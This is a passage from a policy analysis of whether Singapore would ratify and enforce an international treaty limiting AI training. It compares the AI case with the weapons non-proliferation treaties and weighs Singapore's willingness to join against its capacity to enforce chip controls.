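The largest difference is that Singapore's ministers have made the use of AI central to their plans for economic growth, which they never did with nerve gas or plutonium. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, have offices in the country, and its data centres depend on a steady supply of new chips. A limit on AI development would therefore affect companies that the government has tried to attract, whereas the weapons treaties left civilian industry largely free to grow.

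The burden of a training limit would also probably grow with each year of forgone improvements, while the burden of staying out of the nuclear business has been fairly stable for Singapore. A government that ratified a limit when the burden looked small might come to regret it. Von Stein's results are most worrying here because they suggest that promises weaken when the conditions behind them change.

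The weapons treaties also had powerful sponsors. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together and pressed other states to join, and Washington ran much of the later campaign for export controls. No comparable power is sponsoring a limit on AI development. If the United States and China backed a treaty, this difference would disappear, and American control over advanced chips would give Washington unusually strong leverage over Singapore.

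Most governments already regarded chemical and biological weapons as repugnant when they negotiated the bans, so a minister who opposed ratification would have looked bad. People feel no similar repugnance toward a large training run, which may produce a medical model or a dangerous one. An AI disaster could change public opinion quickly, but Singapore's record offers little evidence of how it behaves after such a shock.

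Singapore would probably also have to do more for verification, since the draft treaty includes a chip register and monitoring. The rules would have to change faster, because a computing threshold could be out of date within a year or two, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its lists 22 years after it took effect.

Some differences make Singapore more likely to join. It does not build frontier AI, so it would give up less under a limit than the United States or China would. It is also small and open, and an accident or attack that began elsewhere could badly hurt it. Its position on nuclear weapons was similar, since it had no arsenal to give up and gained from other states' restraint.

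### Joining and carrying out

Singapore's willingness to join a treaty is a separate question from its capacity to implement one, and the evidence on capacity is much stronger. That evidence includes the chemical inspections, the nuclear accounts, and the high independent ranking of its export controls.

Capacity matters because many states lack it. The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows*, a collection of papers on Resolution 1540, describes an "endemic absence of implementation capacity among most countries". According to the Stimson Center's *US Tariffs (Re)Take Center Stage*, all the main weapons treaties rely heavily on national enforcement of trade controls. Singapore's capacity would make it one of the more useful members of an AI agreement, since a poorly run transhipment port could undermine everyone else's controls.

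Singapore's enforcement capacity has limits that matter for AI. The Chinpo prosecution partly failed because of how the regulations were drafted, and the first public chip case came late. Singapore's inspectors have no known experience of checking what a data centre is computing, and few inspectors anywhere have any. Given its chemical and nuclear record, Singapore could probably learn, but it had years to do so in both cases, while the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers allows 120 days for a chip register.

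The evidence on willingness is thinner. It consists mostly of light commitments, some unexplained absences and one refusal of a heavy, unilateral burden. Suppose, for illustration, that Singapore has a 50% chance of ratifying a given AI treaty and a 90% chance of implementing it well if it does, so the chance of both is 45%. Raising the chance of good implementation to 95% would increase the total to only about 48%, while raising the chance of ratification to 70% would increase it to 63%. Better information about Singapore's customs service would therefore improve the forecast much less than better information about what its cabinet would give up.

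A government that takes implementation seriously has more reason to hesitate before ratifying, because it expects to do what the treaty requires. Singapore may be such a government, since it often passes laws before ratifying and points to unfinished legal work when it delays. A state with weak enforcement can easily ratify a strict AI treaty and then do little about it. So if several of Singapore's neighbours ratified quickly and Singapore did not, that would not show that the neighbours were more committed to limiting AI.
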